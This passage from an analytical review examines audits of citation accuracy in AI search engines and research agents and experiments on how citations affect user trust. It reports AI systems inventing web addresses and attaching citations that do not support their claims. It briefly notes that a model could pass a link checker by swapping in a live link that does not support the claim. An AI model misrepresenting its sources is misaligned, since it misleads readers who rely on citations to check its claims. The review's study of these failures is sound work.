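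The researchers measured copying by comparing each supported sentence with the passage the rater had pasted as evidence. They used BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlapping runs of words, and BERTScore, which also counts paraphrases. Bing Chat had the highest BLEU score at 44.1, followed by NeevaAI at 30.0, YouChat at 28.6 and perplexity.ai at 22.3. The engines ranked in the same order on BERTScore. Both measures had a correlation of 0.80 with precision.

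Bing Chat accounts for most of this pattern too. Perplexity.ai copied the least of the four, but its precision was slightly higher than NeevaAI's and nine points higher than YouChat's. Its F1 score was almost the same as Bing Chat's, and raters found its answers more useful. Copying probably explains why Bing Chat was so precise and sometimes so unhelpful, but it does not explain the order of the other three. In the first version of the paper, Liu and colleagues said that an engine could be both useful and reliable in its citations, and that they did not think the trade-off was fundamental.

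A later experiment gives better evidence because it varied the amount of rewording while keeping the sources the same. In *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024) had GPT-4 write an answer out of direct quotations. GPT-4 then rewrote it as a paraphrase, as a shorter answer containing only what the quotations implied, and as a freer answer with added information. They also tested plain extracts from the sources, a version of GPT-4 that looked for citations after writing its answer, and Google's Gemini. Across 480 questions, 31 trained raters tended to find answers more useful the further their wording was from that of the sources.

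Precision stayed between 95% and 100% for all the answers built from chosen quotations, whether or not GPT-4 kept the original wording. Based on the researchers' counts of failures, the share of fully supported sentences fell from about 90% for the quoted answers to about 85% for the shortened ones and 76% for those with added information. It was 43.4% for GPT-4 with citations found afterwards and 15.0% for Gemini, mostly because many of Gemini's sentences had no citation.

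One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer contained four accurate facts about the films and their directors, but not a yes or no. The shortened answer began with "No" and gave both directors' nationalities, but lacked a citation for one of them. The missing evidence was among the quotations GPT-4 had started from, so GPT-4 could have cited it without making the answer less useful. Together with the high precision of the reworded answers, this suggests that much of the trade-off in 2023 came from how the engines worked. A smaller trade-off remains because an answer that goes beyond its quotations will contain some sentences they don't support.

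### How long a full check takes

Rewording also makes citations slower to check. Worledge and colleagues timed raters as they decided whether the citations on a sentence fully supported it. Paraphrasing a quotation added more than 40% to the time, and some of the freest answers took up to three times as long as quoted ones. Raters only have to find a quotation and read it in context, but with a reworded sentence they must also work out whether the new wording means the same thing. The difference remained when the researchers looked only at supported sentences, so bad citations did not cause it.

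Liu and colleagues' raters spent four minutes on a cited answer, which gives a rough idea of how long it takes to check one. The answers were short, averaging 3.6 statements in one group for which the first version of the paper gives a length, which would make the check about a minute per statement. Some of that time went on rating the text and pasting in evidence, which a reader could skip, but the raters had more practice than most readers. At their pace, someone who asked ten questions a day and checked every answer would spend 40 minutes a day on it.

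Reports from research agents take far longer to check. At a minute per sentence, it would take five hours to check whether the cited pages support a report with 300 cited sentences. Checking whether the claims are true is harder. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) note in *DeepFact* that a single difficult claim can take hours to verify and that one report may contain hundreds of claims.

Huang and colleagues also tested how well specialists check AI-written reports. They recruited PhD-level researchers, who proposed questions in fields where they had published and then checked reports on those questions. Some of the claims they checked were hidden tests with known answers, and four in five of these contained a planted error. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly, although they knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on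 passing them. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four further rounds, in which AI checkers supplied evidence and the specialists decided which side had the better case.

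## Audits of newer search engines and research agents

Long reports take so long to check by hand that most audits from 2025 and 2026 use an LLM judge instead. Their results vary widely. In one audit, 97.5% of the relevant statements from Perplexity's research agent were not supported by any listed source. In another, published three months earlier, about 90% of the same agent's citations were accurate. Much of the gap arises because the two audits counted different things, but the 97.5% figure also has other problems.

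### Nine products on 303 questions

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested four generative search engines and five research agents in August 2025. Of the 303 questions, 168 came from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. Many of these questions favor one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" The other 135 came from experts in fields such as meteorology and medicine.

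The researchers copied each answer and its list of sources from the product's website. GPT-5 split the answer into statements and marked the ones that helped answer the question, leaving out introductions and other filler. An LLM judge then compared each statement with each listed source, making about 80,000 decisions.

The researchers used those decisions to calculate several scores. A relevant statement counts as unsupported if no listed source supports it, whether or not it has a citation. Citation accuracy is a simple form of citation precision that scores each cited page separately. The researchers also counted sources that a product listed but never cited.

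| System | Sources listed per answer | Listed but never cited | Relevant statements unsupported | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 18.3 | 0% | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 57.2 | 66.3% | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 32.6% | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity deep research | 7.7 | 57.5% | 97.5% | 58.0% |
| Gemini deep research | 33.2 | 14.5% | 53.6% | 50.3% |
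| GPT-5 with web search | 13.5 | 51.7% | 58.9% | 31.4% |

Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 68% for the other three search engines. YouChat's agent listed about 57 sources per answer but did not cite about 38 of them. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues argue that such lists give a false impression of validation, though they did not test how readers respond to them.

Perplexity's scores for citation accuracy (58%) and for relevant statements supported by sources (2.5%) are hard to reconcile. Its agent averaged 30.1 statements per answer and 0.2 citations per statement, or about six citations per answer. If 58% of those were accurate, three or four citations per answer supported their statements. But only 22.5% of the statements were relevant, or about seven per answer, and if sources supported 2.5% of those, there was about one supported relevant statement for every six answers. The accurate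 citations may have followed statements that GPT-5 marked as irrelevant, but it had been told that sentences with citations are almost always relevant. The researchers may also have averaged the two scores over different sets of answers. Copilot's figures have the same problem.

There are other reasons to treat the individual scores as approximate. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text. The researchers also left out the roughly 15% of source links that would not load, so a statement that relied on one of them could count as unsupported.

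### Fourteen models in the same agent

In their May 2026 audit, Onweller and colleagues compared models instead of products, giving 14 models the same search tools and citation instructions. The scores therefore show how each model performed in the researchers' own agent, and the public versions of ChatGPT or Gemini could do better or worse. The 130 questions came from *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), which has 100 research tasks in 22 fields, and from BrowseComp, a test for browsing agents.

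Ordinary software, not a language model, extracted the claims. It found the links in each report and split the text into sentences. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied that citation to all the preceding uncited sentences. An LLM judge then compared each sentence with the cited page and failed the sentence if the page contradicted or lacked its facts, or if the judge was uncertain.

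| Model | Questions that produced a cited report | Pages on topic | Pages supporting the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 90.0% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.3% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.3% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.3% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 100.0% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
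| Pixtral Large | 16.7% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.0% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 100.0% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30.0% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 40.0% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Newer models did not reliably cite better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored well below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 below GPT-5.2, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat its predecessor. The percentages in the first column are all multiples of 1/30, which suggests that each model answered fewer than 130 questions, perhaps only 30, so small differences may mean little. If there were only 30 questions, Pixtral Large's scores come from five reports.

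Onweller and colleagues also varied how many times two of the models could use their search tools. With two uses, the cited page supported about 79% of GPT-5.4's claims and 80% of Claude Opus 4.6's. With 150, the figures fell to 17% and 58%, although the links still worked and the pages were still on topic.

The researchers attribute this to information overload, in which a model that has to combine more pages mixes up their contents. That is plausible, but their extraction rule may also have contributed. If more searching leads to longer passages with a single citation at the end, the rule assigns more sentences to each page, including some that the citation may not have been meant to cover.

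### Links that do not open

Links worked for almost all the citations from the leading models in that audit, but other systems have done worse. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, from April 2026, checked about 23,000 web addresses that ten systems had cited in answers to the DeepResearch Bench tasks. Software requested each page and, if it failed to open, looked for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. A copy meant the page had once existed, so the researchers counted an address as invented only if the archive had none.

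Between 5.4% and 18.5% of each system's addresses failed to open, and between 3.0% and 13.3% both failed to open and had no archived copy. Gemini's research agent had the highest rate on both measures. For OpenAI's agent, the rates were 10.1% and 3.5%, so about two-thirds of its dead links had once worked. For four of OpenAI's simpler search models, every address that failed to open also lacked an archived copy, but there were only 18 to 35 such addresses per model.

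*ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an invented link. Gemini 2.5 Pro described a system that estimates the number of passengers on a bus from camera images, and linked to a paper called "Vision-Based In-Vehicle Crowd Monitoring" on a site where researchers share their work. The address looks normal, but the page does not exist.

The archive test can also misclassify individual links. The April 2026 paper calls its rates of invented addresses lower bounds, partly because it left out pages that blocked automated visitors. But the archive is incomplete, and a real page it missed would count as invented, which would raise the rates.

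The same researchers gave three models a small program that reports whether a web address works, has stopped working or probably never existed, so that they could replace bad links before finishing an answer. On 435 questions, the share of confirmed dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, often repeated links that the program had flagged as bad, and 7.5% of its links were still dead.

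The program could not classify another 10% to 20% of addresses, mostly because of paywalls and sites that block software. When the researchers opened a sample of these addresses in a real browser, 89% led to working sites. The program does not check a page's content, so a model could pass by replacing a dead link with a live one that does not support the claim.

### Where research agents lose the evidence

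Audits of finished reports can't show which part of an agent made a mistake. In August 2026, Hirsch and colleagues traced unsupported sentences backwards through three open-source agents. They first checked whether the orchestrator, the component that wrote the final report, had accurately represented the material it received and kept the citations. If it had, they checked the component that supplied the material, and continued back until they found a fault or reached the original web page.

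The orchestrator was responsible for 84.7% of the errors in reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, 52.6% in MS-Agent and all of them in TrajectoryKit. The AI-Q figure is surprising because its research notes were faulty far more often than its orchestrator's writing. One reason is that many notes never reach the report. The method also stops at the first fault, so it attributes an error to the orchestrator even if the notes behind the sentence were wrong too.

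About 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports were claims that the component's material did not support. In most of the others, the agent had the information but had lost the complete citation or never had one. A reader can't tell these cases apart without further research, but the citation problems should be easier for a developer to fix. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, mostly made unsupported claims, often attaching a precise statistic to a source that did not contain it.

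Hirsch and colleagues tested two fixes to AI-Q on 50 questions. Giving the orchestrator passages copied from web pages, instead of research notes, raised citation precision from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling it instead not to use information without a citation raised precision to 91.0% and recall to 69.6%. The recall gains of about five points are uncertain because the standard errors are three to four points. Neither fix lowered the reports' overall quality score.

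### The broadcasters' audit of news answers

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC had journalists judge AI answers. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters from 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to all four assistants, and some added questions about their own country.

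The journalists found a significant issue, meaning one that could materially mislead a reader, in 45% of answers. According to the EBU and BBC, sourcing was the most common cause and affected 31% of answers. Gemini had a significant sourcing issue in 72% of its answers, while the other assistants were all below 25%. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in a BBC study from February 2025 to 37% in the new audit. The 37% figure presumably covers only the BBC's part of the audit, because the share for all the broadcasters was 45%.

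The 31% counts whole answers, not individual citations. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) lists fourteen kinds of sourcing failure, including missing sources, partisan sources and pages that do not support the claim. ChatGPT, for example, linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article on the European Union's enlargement goals for 2040, and no official policy of that name exists either. Copilot said that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, accurately citing a Canadian news story from 2023. Sweden had joined in 2024, but an audit that only compared the answer with the cited page would have missed the error.

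### Why the figures differ so much

Three audits from 2025 measured the citation accuracy of some of the same companies' research agents.

| Research agent | *DeepResearch Bench*, June | Li and colleagues, July | Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 78.9% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 81.4% | 72.9% | 50.3% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | Not tested | 58.0% |

OpenAI's scores hardly vary between audits, even though its agent ran on a newer model by August. Gemini's and Perplexity's scores vary so much that their ranking relative to OpenAI's agent reverses. The products may have changed, but the audits also used different methods.

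The choice of which statements to count has the largest effect on the scores. *DeepResearch Bench* evaluates only pairs of a statement and a page cited for it, so a statement without a citation can't lower the score. A later paper, *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (October 2026), uses the same measure. The 97.5% for Perplexity, by contrast, includes relevant statements with no citation.

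Suppose an agent writes a report about the harbour at Port Velmar in ten paragraphs of four sentences, with one citation at the end of each paragraph. Nine of the ten cited pages support the sentence right before the citation. Six other sentences are also supported by the page cited in their paragraph. No listed page supports any of the remaining 25 sentences.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
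| Citation accuracy, if a citation covers one sentence | 9 ÷ 10 | 90% |
| Citation accuracy, if a citation covers its whole paragraph | 15 ÷ 40 | 37.5% |
| Citation recall, if a citation covers one sentence | 9 ÷ 40 | 22.5% |
| Statements that no listed source supports | 25 ÷ 40 | 62.5% |

This agent would look excellent on the first measure but dreadful on the last. The second row follows the extraction rule that Onweller and colleagues used. That rule may be one reason their scores are lower than those in DeepResearch Bench, even though they took some of their questions from that benchmark.

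None of these measures shows how many sentences are false. Li and colleagues checked the uncited statements by having two Gemini models search the web and vote on whether each one was correct. The models judged 95.8% of the uncited statements from OpenAI's agent correct, and 92.2% of those from Gemini's. The researchers had excluded common knowledge, but the remaining claims may have been easier to get right than the cited ones. Google's models were also judging Google's own agent.

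The studies also asked different types of questions. Li and colleagues asked for surveys of academic literature, where a cited paper often states the claim directly. More than half of the questions from Narayanan Venkit and colleagues were about public controversies, and in the 2023 audit, citations were less accurate on open-ended questions than on factual ones. The table from Narayanan Venkit and colleagues doesn't separate the controversy questions from the rest, so it can't show how much they lowered the scores.

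How audits treat dead links makes a smaller difference. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues exclude pages that won't load, whereas Li and colleagues count an invented link as a mismatch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with web search scored 93.7% for citation accuracy in DeepResearch Bench, yet 8.5% of the links it cited there failed to open in the April 2026 study. Some pages may have disappeared between the two tests, but the benchmark probably did not count every dead link as a failure.

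Systems differ widely in citation accuracy even when they are tested the same way. In DeepResearch Bench, which gave every system the same tasks and the same judge, accuracy ranged from 39.4% for one of Perplexity's search models to 94.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with web search. Scores from different audits still can't be ranked against each other, because the audits' methods also affect the scores.

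### How reliable LLM judges are

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had people repeat 100 of the judge's decisions about support and found a correlation of 0.62, which they call moderate. If the judge and the people each answered "supported" half the time, this correlation would mean they agreed on about 81% of cases. The researchers accepted this level of agreement because paying people to make 80,000 decisions would have cost too much.

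Hirsch and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. Their method had a kappa of 0.62 with the final human labels, compared with 0.71 between two people who labelled the same sentences independently. With only 50 sentences, that difference could easily be due to chance. The two people also disagreed quite often. The task was harder than a yes-or-no judgement because it required naming the type of error.

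Other audits give less information about how reliable their automated judges are. Onweller and colleagues say they adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions, but they report no rate of agreement. DeepResearch Bench found that its automatic scoring agreed with experts 71% of the time about which of two reports was better. That figure applies to the quality of the writing and research, but a different model judged whether the citations supported their statements.

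A judge's mistakes can also push all the scores in one direction. Suppose p is the true share of good citations, a is the share of good ones that the judge accepts, and b is the share of bad ones that it wrongly accepts. The audit will then report:

Measured support = p × a + (1 − p) × b

The strictest judge that Leung and colleagues tested accepted 53% of the good citations and at most about 14% of the bad ones. If 80% of a system's citations were good, this judge would accept at most about 45% of all its citations (0.80 × 0.53 + 0.20 × 0.14). The judge that accepted the most good citations would accept up to 68%. A strict judge could therefore account for much of the apparent failure in an audit with low scores, and a judge that accepts too many bad citations could hide failures in an audit with high scores. Comparisons between systems are safer when the same judge scored them all, provided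 that it does not favour one system's style.

### How often human authors get it wrong

Unsupported citations are much older than AI. *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles* opens with a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, that reference numbers may be no more than "the trappings of credibility". Medical researchers have since measured how often sources fail to support the claims that cite them. They call each such failure a quotation error, even if the author has not quoted the source directly.

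Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 quotations. They estimate that 16.9% were wrong, give or take about three percentage points. Roughly half of the errors were serious. In one serious error, an article claimed that a brain disorder leaves short-term memory intact, but the cited source did not mention the disorder. In a minor one, an article referred to "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The error rate has not improved since such studies began in the 1980s.

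In medicine, the error rate also depends heavily on the counting method. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) put it at 25.4%. The drop to 16.9% reflects a change in counting, not more careful authors. Some older studies counted only the references in an article, although authors often cite the same reference more than once. When Baethge and Jergas allowed for this, the 28 studies from their earlier analysis gave a rate of 17.0%.

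None of the medical studies counted claims that should have had a reference but lacked one, so their results are most comparable to citation precision in AI systems. Medical authors score about 83%. The four research agents in DeepResearch Bench scored between 78% and 90%, while every model tested by Onweller and colleagues scored below 77%. The best AI systems may cite about as accurately as medical authors, and it would be unfair to compare any AI system with a perfect human record.

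However, the comparison can't establish that they do. People checked the medical citations, usually against research papers, while LLM judges checked most of the AI citations against web pages. Many of the medical studies also count it as an error to cite a review article for a finding that first appeared elsewhere, but most AI audits would accept such a citation. Error rates vary so widely among the medical studies that Baethge and Jergas would expect a new one to find a rate anywhere between 5% and 46%.

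The 2023 audit of search engines is a closer match in one respect, because people checked the citations. About 10% of those citations gave no support at all, close to the 8.0% of medical quotations with serious errors. But the medical articles had mostly passed peer review, and their authors were writing about their own field. A proper comparison would require people and AI systems to answer the same questions, and the same checkers to judge the citations without knowing who wrote them.

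## Experiments with random and broken citations

A citation that doesn't support its statement does more harm if it makes readers trust the statement more. Audits can't show whether it does, but two teams tested this in experiments in March 2024. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, added random links to some answers, while Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, replaced working links with broken or irrelevant ones. Both teams concluded that even bad citations raise trust. Their results are fairly good evidence that citations raise trust slightly, but much weaker evidence that random citations do.

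### Random links on people's own questions

Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person typed ten questions of their own, and ChatGPT answered each in no more than three sentences. Participants then rated their trust in each answer on a slider from 1 to 10.

Each participant saw either no citations, one per answer or five per answer. The citations were numbers, and a web address appeared only when someone hovered over one. Some participants got links that the researchers called valid, and others got random links taken from earlier participants' questions.

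The paper describes no check that the "valid" citations supported the answers. ChatGPT wrote each answer without sources, and software then entered the answer into Google and attached the first result or the first five. The experiment therefore compares links that were probably on topic with links that almost certainly weren't, and it can't show how people respond to a relevant page that lacks the claim.

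| Citations per answer | Ratings | Average trust (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,064 | 7.73 |
| One | 959 | 8.10 |
| Five | 1,017 | 8.17 |

Participants trusted answers with one or five citations significantly more than answers with none. Ding and colleagues had expected five citations to raise trust more than one, but the difference was only 0.07 points and could easily be due to chance. Overall, citations raised trust by about 0.4 points, or 4.5% of the scale, which is similar to the 0.37-point gap between factual questions and all others.

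### Whether random citations raised trust

The abstract describes the increase in trust as "a result that held true even when the citations were random". Testing this claim would require comparing all the answers that had random citations with all those that had none, and the paper doesn't report that comparison. Sohn et al. (2025) say much the same as the abstract in a summary of earlier research.

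Its main analysis is a regression, which adjusts for age, politics and other characteristics:

Predicted trust = baseline + 0.394 (if the answer has citations) − 0.268 (if they are random)

On the usual reading of the coefficients, relevant citations raised trust by 0.394 points and random ones by 0.126 (0.394 − 0.268). The coefficients 0.394 and −0.268 are both statistically significant, but Ding and colleagues do not report testing whether the sum differs from zero.

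The average ratings suggest a larger effect. Answers with citations averaged 8.14, and 44% of the participants who saw citations got random ones. If answers with random citations scored 0.268 below those with relevant ones, they averaged about 7.99, which is 0.26 above answers without citations. Adjusting for demographics shouldn't cause such a difference, because the researchers assigned people to groups at random. One possible cause is that the researchers coded some participants who saw no citations as "random", since the paper describes a design of three citation counts by two citation types.

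Neither estimate is secure, because the printed analysis code treats all 3,040 ratings as independent. They came in sets of ten from the same people, and some people rate everything highly. When each person gives ten ratings, the true standard errors are larger by a factor of roughly:

√(1 + 9 × r)

Here r is the correlation between two ratings by the same person. The paper doesn't report r, but a value of 0.3 would make the standard errors 1.9 times as large. The overall effect of citations would then be barely significant. The estimates of 0.126 and 0.26 would be indistinguishable from zero, as would the penalty for random citations.

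The paper's one direct test covers only random citations that participants had checked. Answers with these citations averaged 7.55, not significantly lower than the 7.73 for answers without citations (p = 0.38). This result doesn't support the abstract, but it doesn't refute it either, since people who check may have doubted the answer already.

It is also unclear why answers with random citations scored lower than those with relevant ones. Participants hovered over a citation on only about one cited answer in ten, and on the rest they could not tell the two kinds apart. For the checked answers alone to produce an average gap of 0.268, checking a random citation would have to have lowered an answer's rating by nearly three points. Checked answers with random citations were only about 0.7 points below the estimated average for relevant citations. The supplement shows no significant fall in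 ratings after people found a random link, so there is little evidence that finding one made them distrust later answers. Much of the gap may therefore come from chance differences between the 87 people who got random links and the 110 who got relevant ones, or between the questions they asked.

### Nine Google answers with and without references

Li and Aral used a much larger sample of 4,927 adults, chosen to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. Everyone read the same nine answers, which the researchers collected from Google's AI Overviews in January 2024. Five were on policy debates, such as whether gun control reduces crime, and the others covered inflation, jobs replaced by AI, vaccines for adults and climate change.

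The researchers changed how the answers looked but kept the wording the same. One group saw plain answers labelled as AI-made. Another saw them with clickable references, and a third saw them laid out as an ordinary Google result and was told that AI had not written them. Three more groups saw coloured highlighting, ratings from other users, or an explanation of how AI search works. Participants rated each answer from 1 to 7 for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness. The trust score was the average of these five ratings, with bias reversed. Participants also rated how willing they were to share the answer with a friend.

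| Compared with the plain AI answer | Trust | p | Willingness to share | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With references | +0.091 | 0.030 | +0.121 | 0.044 |
| Shown as an ordinary search result | +0.043 | 0.272 | +0.141 | 0.024 |
| With uncertainty highlighting | −0.157 | below 0.01 | −0.179 | 0.002 |
| With ratings from other users | +0.018 | 0.640 | +0.022 | 0.676 |
| With an explanation of AI search | −0.011 | 0.766 | +0.011 | 0.852 |

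The p-values come from a test that reshuffled people between the groups 500 times and counted how often the reshuffled groups differed by at least as much as the real ones. This avoids the problem in the other experiment because it keeps each person's nine ratings together. It also makes the findings look less certain. For the effect of references, the standard regression gave p < 0.001, while the reshuffling test gave p = 0.03.

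References therefore probably raised trust, but by only 1.5% of the scale. When the topics were tested separately, the effect was significant for three of the nine: police oversight, inflation and jobs replaced by AI. A separate test found that the size of the effect varied between topics, which the three significant results alone would not have shown, because an effect can be significant on some topics and not others by chance. References also raised trust more among people without a college degree, people outside the technology industry and Democrats.

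Li and Aral report that labelling the same content as AI-made lowered trust. Their regression supports this, but the effect is not significant in the reshuffling test (p = 0.272). The fall in willingness to share is more reliable, though the label may not be the only cause, because the group told that AI had not written the answers also saw a different layout. Nearly a third of the participants had never used a generative search engine, so attitudes to the label may have changed since.

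### One bad link in an answer

Li and Aral also showed some bad links to the participants whose answers had references. For seven of the nine answers, they made a second version with one link replaced. The new link was broken in five of these and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Each participant saw the bad version of three answers and the good version of the other four, so Li and Aral could compare each person's ratings of answers with and without a bad link.

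A bad link lowered trust by 0.021 points, with a margin of error of about 0.03. The researchers ran the same comparison in three groups where the two versions were identical and found differences of 0.012 to 0.028, so the effect of a bad link was no larger than the noise. Participants also didn't spend more time on answers with a bad link or click more. Even when the first answer had a bad link, they did not trust that answer or later ones significantly less.

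This supports a narrower claim than the abstract's, which says that references raise trust "even when those links and citations are incorrect or hallucinated". Only one link in each answer was bad, so the researchers didn't test an answer whose references were all false. The result also comes mostly from broken links. For the two irrelevant links, the margin of error was about 0.13 points, which is larger than the effect of adding references.

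Two of Google's original answers contained mistakes that their cited sources could have exposed. The answer about government policy to fight inflation recommended higher spending and lower taxes, which fight deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The answer about vaccines said that a booster every ten years was recommended for people aged 19 to 26, but the cited page gave a much wider age range. The researchers left both answers out of the comparison of good and bad links because neither had a valid version. Inflation was still one of the three topics on which references significantly raised participants' trust, even though the answer was wrong.

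### Warnings people can see

Uncertainty highlighting had the opposite effect to references. Green supposedly marked statements for which Google had found similar content on the web, and orange those for which it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. In fact, Li and Aral chose the passages themselves, using green for statements with valid references and orange for claims they had found contradicted online.

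Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average. According to the paper's abstract, this happened whether the stated confidence was high or low, but no group saw green alone. Some answers had both colours and others only orange, and the orange-only answers scored 0.338 points lower than those with both. If people saw the two versions equally often, answers with both colours scored about the same as plain ones, and orange-only answers accounted for the entire fall. Even if only a third of the highlighted answers were orange-only, the two-colour version would have lowered trust by about 0.04 points.

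Orange alone lowered trust by about sixteen times the effect of a bad link. Both are signs that something is wrong with the evidence, but readers can see the orange at a glance, while they have to open a link to find out that it is bad. Participants evidently cared whether the web supported an answer, which makes it more likely that they ignored the bad links because they hadn't noticed the problem.

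Two smaller experiments fit this explanation. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed 21 crowd workers pairs of answers, one of them built from better material. The workers said which answer they trusted more, then judged the same pair again with truthful notes about each answer's quality. Some notes listed supporting passages, and others said that an answer had no traceable origin or had missed part of the topic. The workers trusted the better answer more in 84 of 300 judgements without the notes and in 165 with them. Only the notes changed between rounds, so the workers may have guessed what the researchers wanted. Comments such as "sources are not needed for subjective questions" also suggest that the effect has limits.

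*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) is a study of data-analysis chatbots whose citations opened a window showing the steps and results behind a claim. Participants tended to rate correct claims as more accurate when they had citations, and incorrect claims as less accurate. Citations are supposed to have this effect, but in this study the evidence was beside the claim and short enough to read.

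### Do other experiments find the same effect?

Later experiments give mixed results on whether citations raise trust. *The Effects of Citations and Confirmation Bias on Trust in Chatbots* (2025) tested political questions on topics such as abortion and gun laws. Participants saw screenshots of answers written from a liberal, moderate or conservative viewpoint, with three citations or none. Among the 66 participants whose politics were clearly liberal or conservative, citations had no significant effect. Political agreement mattered far more, and answers that matched the reader's politics scored about 0.55 points higher out of 7 on trust in the chatbot's competence than answers that didn't.

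With six ratings from each of 66 people, this study would probably have missed an effect as small as 0.09 points. It does suggest that citations affect trust much less than prior beliefs do. Participants also couldn't open the citations, which matters if people find citations reassuring partly because they can check them.

He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, had 394 people use a chatbot to research a controversial question and write a short essay. One group saw no sources, and four others saw them in different layouts. None of the layouts had a significant overall effect on how credible people found the chatbot. When sources were listed in a sidebar, credibility rose with the number of citations. The estimated effect of that layout starts at −1.44 on the model's scale and rises by 0.07 with each citation, so it becomes positive only after about 20 citations. That threshold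 is very uncertain, because the −1.44 was not significant and the number of citations participants saw depended on their own conversations.

The sidebar also shifted people's views on the topic further towards agreement, although it did not make the chatbot seem significantly more credible overall. Trust ratings can therefore miss some of the influence of sources. However, He and Liu adjusted their results for how often people hovered over and clicked on sources. The layouts changed that behaviour, so the adjustment may have removed part of the effect they were measuring.

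By contrast, *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources made people more confident in their own answers and appeared to make the chatbot's answer more credible. None of these studies repeats the comparison between random citations and no citations, so the boldest claim in this literature still depends on data from the 87 people who saw random links in March 2024.

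### How checking relates to trust

The two main experiments seem to have conflicting results on checking. Ding and colleagues found that participants who trusted an answer less were more likely to hover over its citations. Li and Aral found that people with more trust in an answer clicked more but spent less time on it. Each extra point of trust was associated with 0.11 more clicks and 1.1 fewer seconds.

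Most of the disagreement comes from what the second team counted. It included every click on the page, even those needed to fill in the six ratings. The analysis also pooled all five groups that saw answers labelled as AI-made, though only one had reference links to open. More than 80% of the ratings came from answers with no references to check. The time measure is better, but someone hurrying through a survey might both spend less time and give high ratings out of habit. Trust explained only about 0.1% of the variation in either measure.

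Hovering is a better sign of checking, although it shows only a web address and not the page. The abstract of the hovering study reports "a significant decrease in trust when participants checked the citations", which sounds as if checking caused the fall. At least three causes are possible:

- **Doubt leads to checking.** Someone who finds an answer suspicious looks at its source and then gives it the low rating they already had in mind.
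- **Checking changes trust.** Someone looks, finds an irrelevant address and marks the answer down. A relevant address might have the opposite effect.
- **Something else affects both.** Cautious people may check more and give lower ratings, and a difficult question may have the same result.

Participants rated their trust after they had the chance to check the citations, so the correlation between checking and trust doesn't show whether distrust led them to check or checking changed their trust. Ding and colleagues favour the first explanation and present the finding as support for the idea that people monitor what they don't trust. If checking changed trust, checked answers with random links should have scored lower than checked answers with relevant links, but the paper gives the average only for those with random links.

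The researchers did assign the number of citations at random. People with five citations were more than twice as likely to check at least once as people with one, yet their average trust was no lower. This is only weak evidence against the idea that checking reduces trust, because checks were so rare that even a one-point drop on every checked answer would hardly have moved the average, and five citations might have raised trust for some other reason.

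A more recent experiment suggests lasting differences between people in how readily they check answers. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 participants six factual questions and a chatbot that answered three of them wrongly. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited. Eighty-two people visited an outside page that wasn't an AI tool for every question, and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more in general were much less likely to look elsewhere. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong made no difference.

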